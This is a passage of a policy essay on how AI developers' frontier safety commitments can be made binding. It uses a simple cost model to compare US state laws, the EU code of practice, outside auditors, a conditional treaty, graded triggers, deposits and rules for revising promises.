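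SB 53 makes it riskier to break a promise quietly. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. If the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic ever led to a dishonest finding, one of these employees could report it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's law has no such protection for employees.

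The European code is stricter in one respect, since it in effect keeps a model off the European market until its developer judges the risk acceptable. A signatory must assess each model fully before putting it on the market, and if it finds the risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and start the assessment again. The developer still writes the criteria for "acceptable" but has to justify them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start date for the Commission's powers to request information, examine models and order recalls.

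Unlike either American law, the code also requires a signatory to estimate, for each major risk, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far. The signatory can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. These estimates put in writing how likely it thinks a trigger is to fire. If a company loosened a safeguard soon after its estimated date had moved closer, the AI Office could ask whether it had learned something about the danger or only wanted to avoid the burden of keeping the safeguard.

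### What legislators removed

Earlier versions of both American laws were stricter. The RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025, preserved in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This prohibition applied regardless of what the company had promised, so the company could not have escaped it by editing its framework. An amendment dated March 27, 2026 replaced this text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and the limit for later ones is $3 million, down from $30 million.

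An earlier draft of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have allowed the attorney general to seek a court order as well as a fine. A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but a court order can require it to stop. The draft would also have required developers to write their protocols in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them, which would have left developers with much less to gain from being vague.

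California legislators considered requiring yearly audits of whether developers had complied with their own protocols. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the requirement would not have started until 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The successive drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the final law left it out. In the model, a duty that begins far in the future should be easy to accept, but this one was dropped despite a delay of more than four years.

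Some of the requirements that survived are easy for an optimist to accept. For example, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) makes a large developer's permission to operate depend on filing a disclosure statement, whatever its model can do. An optimist gives up little by supporting such a law, and so does a pessimist who wants more information. It does not commit either of them to a burdensome response.

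### Outside evaluators and auditors

A larger penalty does little to make the agreement hold if the developer can decide that the trigger has not fired. The table shows which course loses the least for the developer with b = 20 when the capability is present but the evidence is doubtful, assuming the developer is willing to slant its own findings.

| Penalty for reneging | The developer judges | A reliable outsider judges |
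|---|---|---|
| 30 | Declares the trigger unmet and loses nothing | Reneges openly and loses 30 |
| 100 | Declares the trigger unmet and loses nothing | Complies and loses 80 |

This developer complies only when there is both a high penalty and an outside judge. With an outside judge but no high penalty, it breaches the agreement openly instead of quietly evading it, which is useful to the public but doesn't produce the safeguards.

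The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would have much better information than outsiders usually get. They should be able to follow training as it happens and notice when a company ignores its own staff. But the companies promised only access, which would let evaluators contradict a company's account. The company would still decide whether to declare a trigger or stop training, unless it also agreed to give up that power.

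METR's work in 2026 shows how much evaluators can achieve without the power to order a company to do anything. Its report on how fast Anthropic was progressing would have made it awkward for the company to deny that it had met its threshold for automated research, though Anthropic had already warned investors that it might meet it. METR and Redwood Research also found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems.

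An independent audit can establish whether a company followed its procedures. Under the New York draft, a developer would have hired an independent auditor each year and given it unredacted material. The auditor would have listed any failures to comply, assessed whether the managers responsible for compliance had enough power, and signed a report that the developer had to publish with redactions. The auditor would not have decided whether a model had reached a dangerous capability, and an annual audit could easily have come too late. OpenAI began releasing Astra less than a month after its first warning about the model.

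Auditors also need numbers to check. Without them, an auditor can do little more than report that the company used its judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that developers pair each measurable sign of risk with a measurable standard for the safeguards. For instance, if a test score passes a stated level, the classifiers would have to block a stated share of attacks. All twelve companies it evaluated scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

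The choice of auditor matters too. A developer that hires and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, while a government office has to find people who understand the models. The experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and complained that nobody there had the job of tracking frontier AI developments. Their statement is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

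The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside reviews, but it is voluntary. A company that ignores a bad review breaks no law, so the accord might make a breach more visible without making the consequences much worse for the company. That probably made the accord easy for optimists to accept.

### A treaty with a trigger

None of these devices protects a developer from rivals in other countries. In late 2024, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME. Its members, which should include at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The members' public AI safety institutes would decide when that point had been reached. The Observatory argued that these institutes understand model testing and are independent of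 the companies.

Most AI work would continue. The treaty would not restrict narrow systems, such as models for climate research or drug discovery, and a developer could keep building general systems if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a limit. The proposers suggested a limit of 0.002 percent a year, which they described as the level society accepts for nuclear reactors.

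A treaty of this kind could make developers more willing to comply by lowering the cost of a response. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a joint slowdown, that a response costs 100, of which 60 is business lost to rivals. If everyone stops together, the cost falls to 40, and the developer with b = 20 loses only 20 by complying. That is less than the original penalty of 30, so it complies without stronger enforcement. On the day of signing, it expects to gain 2.6. It would still expect to gain 1.4 if the treaty also made it pay the full 40 for a false trigger and the chance of one were 3 percent.

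A country that is behind in AI would lose more from a halt than one that is ahead, and the same is true of companies. The institutes may be independent of the companies, but they belong to governments, and a government that wants to win the race could press its institute to find that the danger is still distant. The proposal does not cover what would happen if the American and Chinese institutes disagreed.

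The risk limit would also bring back the dispute about how dangerous advanced AI is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the sceptics ended with a 0.12 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Spread evenly over 77 years, this is about 0.0016 percent a year, just under the proposed limit of one in 50,000 (0.002 percent). The concerned group's 20 percent is about 0.3 percent a year, or roughly 145 times the limit. The comparison is loose because these forecasts cover all AI systems and a wider range of catastrophes, but it suggests that a sceptical regulator could approve nearly every system, while a worried one could reject almost all of them. No existing test can show that a risk is below the limit, so in practice the decision would depend on the regulator's prior beliefs.

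Delegating the decision is still useful, because the parties can agree on who decides before they know the answer. But choosing the judge and the standard of proof then becomes the hardest part of the agreement. Optimists would probably sign if the institutes had to show that a system was dangerous, but many would refuse if developers had to prove that it was safe.

### Smaller steps

Another approach is to replace one trigger and one large response with a series of smaller ones. In an invented example, the response that costs 100 and brings a benefit of 20 becomes four steps, each with a cost of 25 and a benefit of 5. Complying with a step leaves the developer 20 worse off, so if skipping any one step carries the full penalty of 30, the developer that would have reneged on the whole response complies with every step.

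This depends on people minding a small breach nearly as much as a large one. If the penalty falls to 7.5 because the step is smaller, the developer reneges each time. Small breaches may also attract less attention, since few people will campaign when only a quarter of a safeguard is at stake.

Graded triggers also reduce the loss from a false trigger from 100 to 25. They let outsiders learn from the early steps whether a developer keeps its word, before much depends on it. The European code uses a version of this idea by requiring each signatory's framework to outline which safeguards the signatory would need at each tier of risk.

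However, optimists may be less willing to sign because the lower triggers fire sooner. If the developer gives the four steps chances of 5, 4, 3 and 2 percent, its expected cost is 2.8, slightly below the benefit of 3, so it signs. If the chances are 8, 6, 4 and 2 percent, the expected cost is 4 and it refuses, even though it still gives the final capability a 2 percent chance.

Anthropic's safety levels were already graded. The company complied at the third level but rewrote its promises about the later ones, which were larger steps. Williams and Freund add that the old policy set out safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities, while version 3.0 covers only the next one, because Anthropic came to regard the longer plan as "overly rigid". Smaller steps would have helped only if someone could have divided protection against state-backed thieves into parts that were each affordable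 and worth having.

### Paying in advance

A signer that has already paid for the safeguards has less reason to renege when the trigger fires. In the signing model, preparation that cuts the compliance cost from 100 to 40 would make the developer with b = 20 comply, but the developer would spend almost nothing on that preparation on its own. If the commitment requires the preparation, the goodwill from signing can offset the expense. After allowing for a 2 percent chance of losing 20 at the trigger, the developer would accept an advance cost of up to 2.6.

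Pessimists could contribute the rest. A pessimist who thinks the trigger has a 50 percent chance of firing and values the response at 500 would gain 250 in expectation if a developer that would have reneged complied instead. A government or foundation with that view should be willing to pay for research on security and safeguards that companies could then use. The optimist gets protection at low cost against an event it thinks unlikely, and neither side has to change its forecast. This arrangement is closer than most frameworks to the contingent contracts that negotiation teachers recommend.

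Williams and Freund's suggestion of minimum staffing or investment works this way. It is easy to check, because outsiders can count people and money more reliably than they can judge whether a safeguard is adequate. But a company could meet the minimum and still lack adequate security when the trigger fires.

A deposit would strengthen the incentive to keep the promise. Suppose the developer hands 70 to an independent body and forfeits the money if it reneges. Together with the original penalty of 30, this raises R to 100. If tying up the money costs 1 percent of the deposit, or 0.7, the developer with b = 20 still gains 0.7 by signing, as long as it doesn't fear false triggers. A deposit would also make rewriting the promise more expensive, provided the developer could not withdraw the money by changing the terms. A trusted judge would still be necessary, because the body holding the deposit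 would need the authority to decide that a breach had occurred.

### When a firm promise is the wrong one

A binding promise that suited the evidence when a developer made it may later require something wasteful or harmful. A 2020 promise to pause at the first sign of deception would be an example. The promised response can also become outdated. A complete halt on Astra would have delayed a dangerous model, but it would also have kept defenders from using the model to find weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic similarly argued that pausing alone would help its rivals.

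Firm terms can also draw effort away from dangers that nobody listed. The breach at Hugging Face happened before OpenAI had rated any of its models Critical, and a company with firm duties at that threshold might have focused on it even more. In the model, keeping a promise that has become pointless is equivalent to responding to a false trigger, because the developer loses 100 for no benefit. A careful developer could therefore refuse firm terms even if it trusted the tests completely.

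A developer can describe almost any expensive response as outdated. In an ordinary contract, the other side has to agree before the terms change, so a builder can't give himself another month by publishing a justification. A public promise has no other side that must agree, and SB 53 does not create one. A regulator or independent board could take that role and approve a change when the developer had learned something about the danger, but not when it had learned only that the safeguards were expensive. The developer would need to trust that body not to refuse every change, and pessimists would need to trust it not to approve every change.

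Timing rules would require less trust. The leaders of the European drafting group wanted the code itself reviewed at regular intervals, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. Developers could set similar rules for their own frameworks, with stricter terms taking effect at once and looser ones only after a notice period.

The notice would have to be long. Anthropic removed its promise to pause on February 24, 2026, and declared on November 10 that the threshold for automated research had been met. Six months' notice would have expired in August. A year's notice would have left the old promise still in force in November and given the company a strong reason not to declare the threshold met.
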